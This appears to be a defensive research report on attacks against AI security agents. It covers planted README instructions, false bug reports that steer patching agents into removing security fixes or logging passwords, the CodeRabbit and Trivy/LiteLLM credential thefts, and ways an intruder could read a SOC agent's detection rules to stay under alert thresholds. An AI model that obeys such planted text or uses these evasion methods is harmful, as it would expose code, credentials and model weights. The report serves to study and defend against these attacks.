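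The 89% figure is a poor guide to how auto mode would handle Friendly Fire. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, whereas running a security script after a request for security testing looks normal. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but doubts that any version could stop a malicious package whose instructions look like a routine step in running tests.

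People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they were bad rather than dangerous, so the figures don't measure how well people detect danger. Still, a security team could decide once that an agent must never run code from a library under review, instead of judging every command.

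### Isolation

Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings block most of the attack. His best point is that a sandbox works even if neither the model nor the user recognises the danger. Without network access, the attacker's program can't send out data or download more malware.

Some of his other claims are too strong. He writes that by default a developer would see and approve each proposed command, but Trębacz and colleagues explain that commands within the sandbox run without approval. He also recommends a filter to block scripts from the library, but his example looks for certain file extensions, so it would miss the runs in which the agent started `code_policies` directly.

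A sandboxed program can also change any file it has write access to. If an engineer puts the library in the same folder as the company's own code, the program could change that code, and the engineer might later run the altered code outside the sandbox. A disposable machine that holds only the library avoids this problem. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in isolation, with restricted network access and no cloud credentials or SSH keys within reach, and Willison agrees.

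Attackers can sometimes escape from a sandbox, as AI Now points out, but to do so they need a second flaw as well as a convincing README. Finding that flaw takes skill or money. A frontier lab has to take the risk seriously because well-funded spies may target it. Even so, an isolated reviewer without credentials is a much less useful target than an agent on an engineer's laptop.

The labs use these modes themselves. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, and by April 2026 auto-review accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed with the Codex desktop app. Both companies also limit what their agents can reach. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that require a sandbox and restrict network access, and Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort in this area into containment.

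These policies either predate Friendly Fire or are separate from it, so they aren't responses to it. AI Now told both companies about the attack, which falls outside their programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

### Reviewing without running code

An agent that can only read files can't run the attacker's program, even if the README recommends it. It also can't run the library's tests or confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it. Vaughan suggests the less restrictive option of telling the agent not to run anything from the library. A similar instruction prevented nearly all the attacks in Shah's log experiment, but Vaughan doesn't report testing this one against Friendly Fire.

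AI Now's advice would rule out even a read-only reviewer if people used its verdict to make security decisions. Such a reviewer can be wrong, as Cloudflare's test of misleading comments showed. But a company can investigate the reviewer's warnings without ever letting its approval replace another check. A misled reviewer would then waste some time without making the company more likely to install malware.

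Skipping AI review has its own risk if nobody else examines the code. In this case the review created the danger, because the altered geopy never calls the attacker's program and using the library would not have run it. But an attacker who can change a library can often add malicious code that runs when people install or use it. In April 2026, for example, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models, to steal credentials.

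Friendly Fire mainly gives attackers a way to reach organisations that are careful enough to review a library before using it. Those organisations can stop using agents that can run commands without losing protection if people, conventional scanners or read-only models take over the reviews. If nothing replaces the agents, the organisations avoid Friendly Fire but become more vulnerable to ordinary malicious packages. Milanov and Khlaaf don't compare these risks, so their experiment can't show that an organisation would be safer without an AI reviewer.

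## Bug reports that make AI patching agents write unsafe code

A patching agent is a language model that repairs software based on bug reports. It reads a report, searches the project for the code responsible and usually tries to reproduce the bug. Then it changes the code, runs the project's tests and submits the change as a pull request.

An attacker could use a bug report to steal credentials, as Guan did, or to request a bad repair. In the second case, the agent does its normal job with its normal permissions and produces a plausible fix that adds a weakness or removes a protection. The attacker can exploit the change once the project has released the code.

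### Fifty-one false bug reports

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested this in a laboratory on private copies of five popular Python projects. They used SWE-agent, an open-source research system, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They had a small, downloadable model write 51 reports in the style of a hurried, annoyed developer, at a cost of about 0.03 cents per report.

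One bug report said that a recent security fix to Django, a widely used framework for building websites, was rejecting legitimate web pages. The report named the vulnerability that the fix addressed and requested removal of the new check. SWE-agent removed it, which brought the vulnerability back.

| What the report asked for | Reports | Patches that did what the attacker wanted | Patches that failed the project's tests |
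|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Add code that attacks the CI/CD workflow | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Do pointless work | 13 | 13 | 1 |

SWE-agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. The attacks in the last row only waste time and money. Without them, 33 of 38 reports (87%) succeeded. The study covered one agent and one model from 2025. Two experts judged the patches by reading them, so the study doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

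The researchers also tried filtering the reports before the agent saw them. The best filter was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short prompt asking whether a report looked suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 false reports and 3 of 100 genuine ones. Filters built to detect prompt injection or harmful requests did much worse. Meta's Llama Guard flagged none, and the best of the others flagged five. A request to remove a troublesome check contains none of the patterns these filters are trained to detect.

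After the repair, GitHub's code scanner CodeQL found nothing wrong with any of the patches. GitHub Copilot's automatic review raised security concerns about 30 of them, but many of its warnings were in low-confidence comments that a reviewer has to open. Together, o4-mini and Copilot caught 35 of the 51 attacks, assuming a person read Copilot's comments and acted on them.

### How a patch can pass every test and still be unsafe

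Suppose people can't log in to a website if they type their email address with capital letters. A bug report describes the problem correctly, then suggests logging the full login request whenever a login fails, so that developers can diagnose such problems more easily. The agent makes the site ignore capitalization in email addresses and adds the logging. But the login request includes the password, so the site now writes a password to its log after every failed login. Many of these passwords will be one letter off from the real one or will be the user's password for another account.

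| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The site accepts a correct password | Pass | Pass |
| The site rejects a wrong password | Pass | Pass |
| The site accepts an address with capital letters | Fail | Pass |
| The log contains no password after a failed login (nobody has written this test) | Would pass | Would fail |

The patch looks like an improvement because all three of the project's tests pass, one of them for the first time. Each test gives the site a particular input and compares the response with the expected one. The security property concerns the program's log, which the tests don't check, and it has to hold for every input. A developer could check it by trying to log in with an invented password and searching the log for that password, but only if someone thinks of that test.

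### Correct repairs with a flaw added

While Przymus and colleagues' reports mostly described invented problems, Peng, Song and colleagues (*When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, 2025) added bad advice to reports of real bugs. They counted an attack as successful only if the patch fixed the bug, passed all the tests and contained the intended weakness. With GPT-5 mini running in OpenHands, another open-source agent, 40.7% of attempts to introduce a weakness that exposes sensitive information succeeded.

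Advice to log more data worked best, probably because it sounds harmless and developers often do it. Other weaknesses, such as running a user's text as code, were harder to induce. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* reports an average success rate of 14.0% across four kinds of weakness for Claude Sonnet 4, the most susceptible of four models. Even without an attack, 4.3% to 6.0% of the models' correct patches contained a weakness.

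Telling the agent to write secure code helped only a little. For the model Kimi K2, this instruction reduced the success rate of the logging attack from 54.2% to 43.3%. The rate was 0.8% when nobody attacked. The researchers also forced the agent's intermediate steps to match a recording of a clean run, and the attack still worked 47.5% of the time. The model still had the bad advice in its input when it wrote the patch. A monitor that only watches which files an agent opens and which commands it runs would therefore miss the attack.

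Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, altered the technical details of real bug reports so that the agent added a flaw that only unusual inputs would trigger, and ordinary tests never reached it. Across 12 combinations of agent and model, 71% to 91% of the patches that fixed the bug also contained the flaw, though the 91% came from a combination that fixed only 11% of bugs. The researchers could trigger the flaw in 10% to 73% of correct patches, and may have missed inputs that would have triggered it in others.

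When they tried Peng and colleagues' method, at most 20% of correct patches contained a flaw. They were adding a different kind of flaw and counted it only if the rest of the program used the vulnerable code. Success rates in this research depend so heavily on such choices that a single figure is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project.

### What newer models do with wrong advice

Stronger models have appeared since, but much of the evidence about their patches comes from tests without an attacker. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password-manager company 1Password, examines 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including the Gemini CLI problem that Meged helped uncover.

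Only 26% of the patches fixed the vulnerability without breaking anything else. That rose to 31% when the models received carefully checked information about the vulnerability, and fell to 15% when the information was wrong about the cause or the right way to fix it. The researchers were imitating honest mistakes, but an attacker who wanted to keep a vulnerability open could report it first with a deliberately misleading explanation, leading the agent to write a fix that doesn't work.

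According to TechRadar's *Shock horror*, 49.3% of the patches in 1Password's test left at least one way to exploit the original vulnerability, 2.3% fixed it but introduced a new security problem, and 2.2% left it exploitable and also introduced a new problem. 1Password chose vulnerabilities that needed complicated fixes, and critics told the company that its limits on cost and tools may have held the models back. *PatchBench* (2026) found a higher success rate on its own set of vulnerabilities, where Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 58.2% of the tasks when it could spend up to $25 on each. The agents often added an incomplete check where the symptom appeared instead of fixing the cause.

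*Beyond the Payload* (2026) did include an attacker, who planted text in a project's files. When a user asked the agent to fix a bug, the attack succeeded in 15% of trials against Codex with GPT-5.5 and 2.6% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked it to run the tests, the rates were 45% and 12.5%. The lower rates for bug fixing don't mean that these agents would resist a false bug report, because the attacker writes the task in such a report, whereas an agent can ignore an odd instruction in a file and still do its task.

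### An attempt on a documentation project

Microsoft saw an attacker try to turn a GitHub issue into a harmful patch in the documentation project fork mentioned earlier. The project's workflow started an AI agent whenever anyone opened an issue. The agent had three tools, which let it search the repository, read a file and create a pull request. It used them to propose adding the attacker's token-stealing code to a page.

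The attacker had no write access and didn't need to steal any. A patching agent can hardly do its job with fewer than those three tools, so least privilege would not have prevented the harmful proposal. But the agent could only propose the change. It couldn't affect anyone until a maintainer or an automatic rule merged the pull request, and Microsoft doesn't report that either did.

It is hard to tell how common such attempts are. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but agents can read. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small model followed 19% of them. After they removed the hidden comments, no model followed any. Their search could not find false bug reports like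 the ones Przymus and colleagues wrote, which contain no hidden text, so the true number of attempts could be much higher.

### Tests and scanners

Half of the patches that undid a security fix failed the project's tests. Developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability, which probably explains why these attacks were easier to catch than the ones on CI/CD workflows, where every patch passed. Such tests are more useful if the agent can't change them. A project can also require a security engineer to approve any patch that reverses an earlier security fix.

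A test based on one known attack is much weaker evidence that a new repair is complete. *CodeMechanic* (2026) examined patches that had passed a replay of the attack that revealed the flaw. One patching system produced 23 patches that blocked the reported problem without breaking the program, but only five were equivalent to the developers' repair. Several fixes in 1Password's study were similarly limited. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often blocked certain characters in the input but left the dangerous function in place, where a different input might still reach it.

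Scanners can add some protection. Chen and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable only if Bandit, a free scanner for Python code, detected the flaw, so running Bandit would have caught every attack they counted as successful. But CodeQL detected none of Przymus and colleagues' patches, and scanners also raise many doubtful alerts. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), three scanners produced 1,383 alerts about OpenHands' patches, but only 195 remained after the researchers required most of the scanners to agree.

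### A second model as reviewer

Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to distinguish vulnerable patches from an equal number of harmless ones. It was right 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the set of patches it had written itself, so this small test gives no evidence that a model is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes.

Different checks can still miss the same attacks. In Przymus and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini caught everything that GPT-4.1 mini caught with the same prompt, so adding GPT-4.1 mini would have caught nothing more. Combining o4-mini with Copilot's review helped more, but less than their separate results suggest. Of the 38 reports that sought a vulnerability, o4-mini missed 16 and Copilot missed 10. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about four attacks, but they both missed seven, five of which were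 requests to undo a security fix. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a team shouldn't estimate its protection by multiplying the failure rates of its checks. Running the project's tests as well would have caught three more of the 51 attacks.

A second model that reviews the patch should judge its security from the code alone. If it reads the attacker's bug report, it may accept the report's account of the problem, just as the first model did. Hiding the report is an easy way to remove this source of shared error. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found that a reassuring description can lead AI reviewers to approve code that reintroduces a known vulnerability, and that hiding the description restored detection in every affected case.

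### Human review

An experienced developer and a security specialist read all of Przymus and colleagues' bug reports. The reports looked plausible at first, but after a closer look the two experts thought people could stop most of them. Code that sends secrets to an outside server was an obvious warning sign, but requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise. The experts presumably knew the reports were attacks, so a busy maintainer would probably do worse.

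Maintainers sometimes let flaws through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that accepted Codex pull requests contained 29 instances of a flaw that can expose files outside the intended folder. An ordinary scanner could detect all 29, yet it found nothing in the rejected Codex pull requests. Some patches are also too long for anyone to read. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* reports that one OpenHands patch for Django was more than 500,000 lines long.

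Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them as well as reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now. For a frontier lab, that means someone who knows the affected code has to spend time on each patch. An attacker can create this work very cheaply, since SWE-agent spent an average of 87 cents on each report before anyone looked at the result.

A false bug report could also fool a human developer, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens. But a developer who writes a fix has to work out why the existing code is there, and may discover that the check blamed for the bug prevents an attack. A reviewer who receives a finished patch with passing tests can approve it without finding out what the check was for.

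## Security tools as stores of credentials and sensitive logs

Many AI security tools hold credentials for other systems, and an attacker who breaks into one can take them all at once without changing any of the tool's conclusions. In January 2025 a researcher at Kudelski Security broke into CodeRabbit, a service that uses language models to review pull requests, and obtained a key that gave access to code belonging to tens of thousands of its customers.

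### How one pull request opened CodeRabbit

Customers install CodeRabbit as a GitHub App and let it read and change code in the repositories they choose. When someone opens a pull request, CodeRabbit reviews it with a language model and runs conventional programs that check code for mistakes, including RuboCop for Ruby code.

In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes how he used RuboCop to run his own code on CodeRabbit's production server. RuboCop reads a settings file from the project it is checking, and that file can name an extension for RuboCop to load and run. Amiet signed up for a free trial, created a private repository and submitted a pull request containing a settings file, an extension and enough ordinary Ruby code to make CodeRabbit start RuboCop. The extension then sent him the server's environment variables.

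CodeRabbit normally ran such programs in a sandbox, but it ran RuboCop outside the sandbox. The attack did not require a language model to follow a planted instruction. CodeRabbit's model posted a comment warning that the pull request contained a critical security risk, while the service ran the code.

The variables included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a GitLab access token, and the address and password of CodeRabbit's database. The most valuable was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App. Anyone holding it could get an access token for any account that had installed the app, then copy or change code in the repositories that account had let the app access, including private ones. Each token expired quickly, but the holder could get new ones until CodeRabbit replaced the key.

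Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million, which was CodeRabbit's own count of the repositories it reviewed. That count probably included repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key couldn't open. By August 2025, the key covered more than 80,000 installations. Each had access to at least one repository, and some had access to all of an organisation's code. The key could therefore open a very large but unknown number of repositories. Amiet tried it on only a few installations, to avoid disrupting the service.

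He reported the flaw on 24 January. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. Its investigation found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

The CodeRabbit attacker used his own repository, and his victims only had to be customers of the same service, whereas the attack on Claude Code Security Review required a pull request to the victim's repository. A frontier lab that had given CodeRabbit access to its private code would have exposed that code even if it never accepted outside contributions.

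Qodo Merge, an AI reviewer that competes with CodeRabbit, had a similar weakness in its default configuration. Kudelski Security had earlier used a pull request comment to steal its GitHub token, which allowed changes to the repository under review.

Criminals have also used a single AI product to reach many companies. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy customer records from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's analysts estimated that the thefts affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the records for passwords and cloud keys, which customers sometimes include in requests for technical support. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data stolen from it. Drift wasn't a security tool, but its tokens let the attackers into these accounts without having to break into each company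 separately.

### How Trivy became a credential stealer

In February 2026, hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the scanner Trivy. Trivy uses no language model, but it often runs in CI/CD workflows that have access to credentials.

Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials after that theft but missed some. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that an attacker used still-valid credentials to publish malicious versions on 19 March. An advisory distributed by Docker adds that Aqua hadn't revoked all the old credentials at the same time. The attacker named the malware after TeamPCP, the group that also planted messages to AI scanners in its malware. The attacker could have chosen the name to mislead investigators, but the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

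Many workflows run Trivy through a GitHub action referenced by a version tag, as many do with Claude Code Action. The attacker pointed 76 of the action's 77 tags to malicious code. About half of the new 204-line script stole credentials, and the rest ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

On GitHub-hosted runners, the malware searched the memory of the program that manages each job. That memory holds the job's secrets, so the malware could find ones that the workflow had never passed to Trivy. On companies' own runners, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. It also collected network routes and command histories, which could help an intruder find the next machine to attack.

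The malicious action was available for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate credentials.

An AI code reviewer often runs in the same place as Trivy, with access to the same credentials, so a malicious update to the reviewer could do the same damage. The attacker had to take over Trivy's release process before stealing from its users, but an outsider may be able to hijack an AI reviewer through prompt injection in the code it reads. The reviewer therefore needs both verified updates and protection against prompt injection, because neither defense addresses the other attack.

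### From Trivy to companies that work with frontier labs

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects software to AI services. Its developers used Trivy to scan it before each release. On 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were live for about 40 minutes. They searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, then sent what they found to the attacker.

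*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies three mistakes in the project's CI/CD process: every step shared one environment, that environment held long-lived release credentials, and the process downloaded Trivy without specifying an exact version. Running Trivy separately would have kept the release credentials out of its reach. Specifying a known safe version would have kept out the malicious one, as it did for people using LiteLLM's official container image, whose build specified the exact version of each package.

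LiteLLM is so popular that many people could have downloaded the malware in forty minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives its monthly downloads as 97 million, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes on average. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, so the 90,000 figure isn't an estimate of the number of victims. Other AI software, including agent frameworks, often installs LiteLLM automatically, so a company could have received the malware without choosing LiteLLM.

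One of the victims was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. Mercor didn't answer questions about the claim, and it is unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data.

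Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a report by *Wired* that Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* summarises. OpenAI said the breach didn't affect its users' data and began checking whether its proprietary training data had been exposed, Benzinga reports. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April. The evidence becomes weaker along the chain:

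| Step | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker published malicious versions of Trivy | Aqua's investigation | Confirmed |
| Trivy exposed LiteLLM's release credentials | LiteLLM's account of its own investigation | Probable |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor's statement | Confirmed, with few details |
| Lapsus$ took four terabytes from Mercor | The group's claim and samples | Unconfirmed in full |
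| Thieves obtained frontier labs' training data or methods | Press reports and the labs' responses | Unconfirmed |

These accounts contain no evidence that the attackers entered a frontier lab's own systems or took model weights. But a lab's data supplier may know what the lab is trying to teach its models and how it judges their answers. If the supplier uses a compromised security scanner, the lab can lose valuable research even if it never uses that scanner.

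LiteLLM was attacked again in October 2026, after it had rebuilt its release process with isolated steps. In May its staff had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They removed the file but didn't revoke the key. An attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) counts three stolen GitHub tokens in total.

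The attacker published another malicious version on 21 October, and people downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Less than five hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. This attack also required no mistake by a model, because the master key gave access to the agent tool, which held credentials powerful enough to take over the whole project.

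Aqua and LiteLLM both noticed a leak but failed to revoke every credential it had exposed. Cline also failed to revoke an exposed credential when it deleted the wrong npm token. This mistake is easier to make when one tool holds many credentials, because the organisation needs an accurate list of them and an attacker may have used some of them to obtain others.

### What an intruder can learn from a SOC agent

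A SOC agent usually holds less source code than a code reviewer, but it may expose more information about the organisation because it can search logs from many systems. Even a read-only agent can therefore be valuable to an intruder.

Some logs contain working credentials, for instance when an engineer types a password as part of a command or a program puts an access token in a web address. Monitoring software then copies the password or token into the SIEM, where anyone who can search the logs can find it. Someone with only read access to the logs can therefore gain the ability to change another system. Software can remove credentials before storing the logs, but it works best on those with a recognisable format and may miss an ordinary password.

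The logs can also show an intruder which systems to target and who has access to them. Suppose an intruder controls an engineer's laptop at a frontier lab and wants the model weights. Scanning the network for the servers that hold them could set off an alert. An intruder who can search the SIEM might instead find the servers' names, the few people who log in to them, the computers those people use and the hours they work. The intruder still couldn't read the weights, but would know whose credentials to steal.

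Detection rules show an intruder what the SOC will miss. If a rule raises an alert when more than 50 gigabytes leave a server in an hour, an intruder can copy 40 gigabytes an hour and finish a 500-gigabyte theft in twelve and a half hours. Other rules might still detect the copying, but the intruder could check those too. If a rule exempts an account, such as the one that makes nightly backups, that account is worth stealing. The agent's case notes could also show whether the SOC has noticed the intrusion.

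An intruder who gains the agent's response permissions can act on this information. They might release a compromised laptop from isolation, disable the account of the analyst investigating it, or add an exemption for their own activity. If the intruder works through the agent, their searches may look normal, because the agent routinely searches large amounts of sensitive data.

Most of this risk existed before SOCs used language models. A SIEM already collects the logs in one place, and human analysts and older automation have accounts that can search them. An agent adds another way to reach the same logs. Outsiders can sometimes influence an agent through a log entry, whereas they can't normally send instructions to an analyst's account. The added risk is smallest when the agent can search only what it needs for the alert it is handling, and greatest when it inherits an administrator's account.

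### Counting the systems one credential can reach

CodeRabbit changed its design after the attack. The company's *Our security posture* (2025) describes giving each review its own sandbox, with a short-lived token for the repository under review and no other credentials. An attacker who runs code in that sandbox could use the token to access only that repository, whereas the key Amiet took gave access to every installation. These are the company's own claims about its design. The sandbox can still connect to the internet when a program needs it, so an attacker could probably still send out that repository's code.

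A SOC agent can work in a similar way. Suppose a lab monitors 5,000 computers and its agent investigates 200 alerts a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. Each investigation takes up to 30 minutes and involves three computers. The lab can give the agent one shared account with access to all 5,000 computers, or issue a new credential for each alert that covers only the three computers involved and expires after 30 minutes.

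| What the intruder steals | Exposed with a shared account | Exposed with a credential for each alert |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | 5,000 computers until someone revokes it | 3 computers for at most 30 minutes |
| Every credential the agent receives in a day | 5,000 computers | At most 600 computers over the day, about 12 at any moment |
| Control of the system that issues the credentials | 5,000 computers | 5,000 computers |

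A single theft of the short-lived credential exposes less than a thousandth as many computers. The advantage shrinks if the intruder can stay inside the agent all day, but the intruder then has to act during each short period, which gives the lab more chances to notice. The last row shows that the lab still has a powerful credential, now held by the system that issues the short-lived ones. Moving it still helps if that system never reads logs, runs outside code or uses a language model to decide who gets access.

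Giving each investigation its own credentials also makes an attack easier to trace and contain. The lab can match each logged action to a particular alert, and can stop one investigation while the others continue. If the agent's 200 daily investigations share an account, the lab may not be able to tell which of them involved the intruder, and revoking the account stops them all.

Some investigations need wider access. When an engineer's token has been stolen, the SOC has to search all 5,000 computers for signs of its use, and an agent whose credential covers only the engineer's laptop would miss the rest of the intrusion. A lab can let the agent search every computer for that one token without giving it access to every log, and can grant permission to isolate computers separately.

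An intruder may also be able to choose which credentials the agent receives. Repeated failed logins to a server that holds model weights would raise an alert, and the lab's system might then give the agent permission to act on that server. If the intruder has planted instructions in the username field and the agent follows them, the intruder can use the agent's access to the server. Issuing credentials for each alert limits how many systems a hijacked agent can reach, but the lab still has to decide which servers the agent should never be given access to in response to an alert.

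## Designs that limit what a hijacked security agent can do

Short-lived, narrow credentials limit how many systems a hijacked security agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse the access it has. A lab can reduce this risk by choosing a model that rarely follows planted text, and by designing the system so that the model can do little damage when it does.

### How often current models obey planted text

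The best models are much harder to hijack than those of early 2026. Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety problems. It holds public competitions in which people hide instructions in material that an agent will read, then builds benchmarks from their attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

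Gray Swan's benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds. The results below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which reproduces figures published with Opus 5 in July, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which reports Gray Swan's own results of December 2026:

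| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, so the tests or settings must have differed, and only scores from the same source are comparable. Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini in the December results. The score of Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, should concern any SOC that wants to keep its logs private by running a downloadable model on its own servers.

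The improvement was larger in OpenAI's internal test, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% before. But OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both the test and the model's training, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it isn't entirely independent of the labs, since its competition paper (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

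Results from other tests are less consistent. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but with a sample that small, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, using long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor also says that no other known benchmark has broken Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% success rate that Gray Swan measured.

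None of these figures measures how often a false log entry planted by an intruder misleads a model. Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and an attack succeeds when the agent takes a harmful action such as stealing data, so wrongly closing an alert might not count. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions; logs are full of similar text.

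### Repeated and adaptive attacks

Even a success rate of 0.1% gives an attacker about an 18% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. For a success rate of p and n attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An outsider can produce 200 log entries in a few minutes by failing to log in 200 times.

Measured success rates grow more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would imply about 3% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The gap is bigger for the older Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when it controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy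 to break and others resist almost every attack. A lab therefore can't tell from a published average which kind of target its own SOC agent is, and has to attack that agent repeatedly to find out.

Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules). Earlier tests had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but had used attacks that took no account of the defence. The researchers adjusted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were laboratory attacks, some with more time and information than an outsider would have, and the models were older than today's. Buyers should ask whether the people who tested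 a product knew how it worked and could revise their attacks.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on the 7,132 working attacks found by one program, and another copy on the 4,282 found by a second program. New attacks then hijacked the first copy in up to 19 of 40 tasks and the second in up to 11. The larger collection seems to have consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

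The researchers then rewarded the attack program for finding new techniques and trained models to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average against two of these models. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were known weak spots.

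Filters can keep an agent from finishing its work even when they block attacks. In the same research, a filter called PromptGuard blocked one type of attack slightly more often than the retrained model did, but it discarded every email or document it flagged. The agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks while under attack. In a SOC, the discarded entry may be the main evidence of an intrusion. Filters can also fail to recognise an attack. Shah found that cloud companies' filters missed nearly all the commands he planted.

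David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be eliminated. The newer results are consistent with that view, since even the best scores on Gray Swan's benchmark are above zero. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded the same in December 2025. David C warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He recommends deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output.

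### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published the Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, and Microsoft recommends it for AI workflows. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or data, and changing things or communicating externally. The reasoning is that stealing data through prompt injection requires all three, because the agent has to read the planted text, reach something valuable and send it out. The Comment and Control attack worked because the AI code reviewers read strangers' pull requests, had access to credentials and posted public comments. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft, but would also have removed a function. If an agent needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise it.

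An agent can follow the rule and still do harm. In the documentation project Microsoft described, the agent needed no secrets to propose a malicious change, so it used only two of the three properties. The rule also doesn't prevent false conclusions. In Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment, planted messages misled an AI analyst that had no tools.

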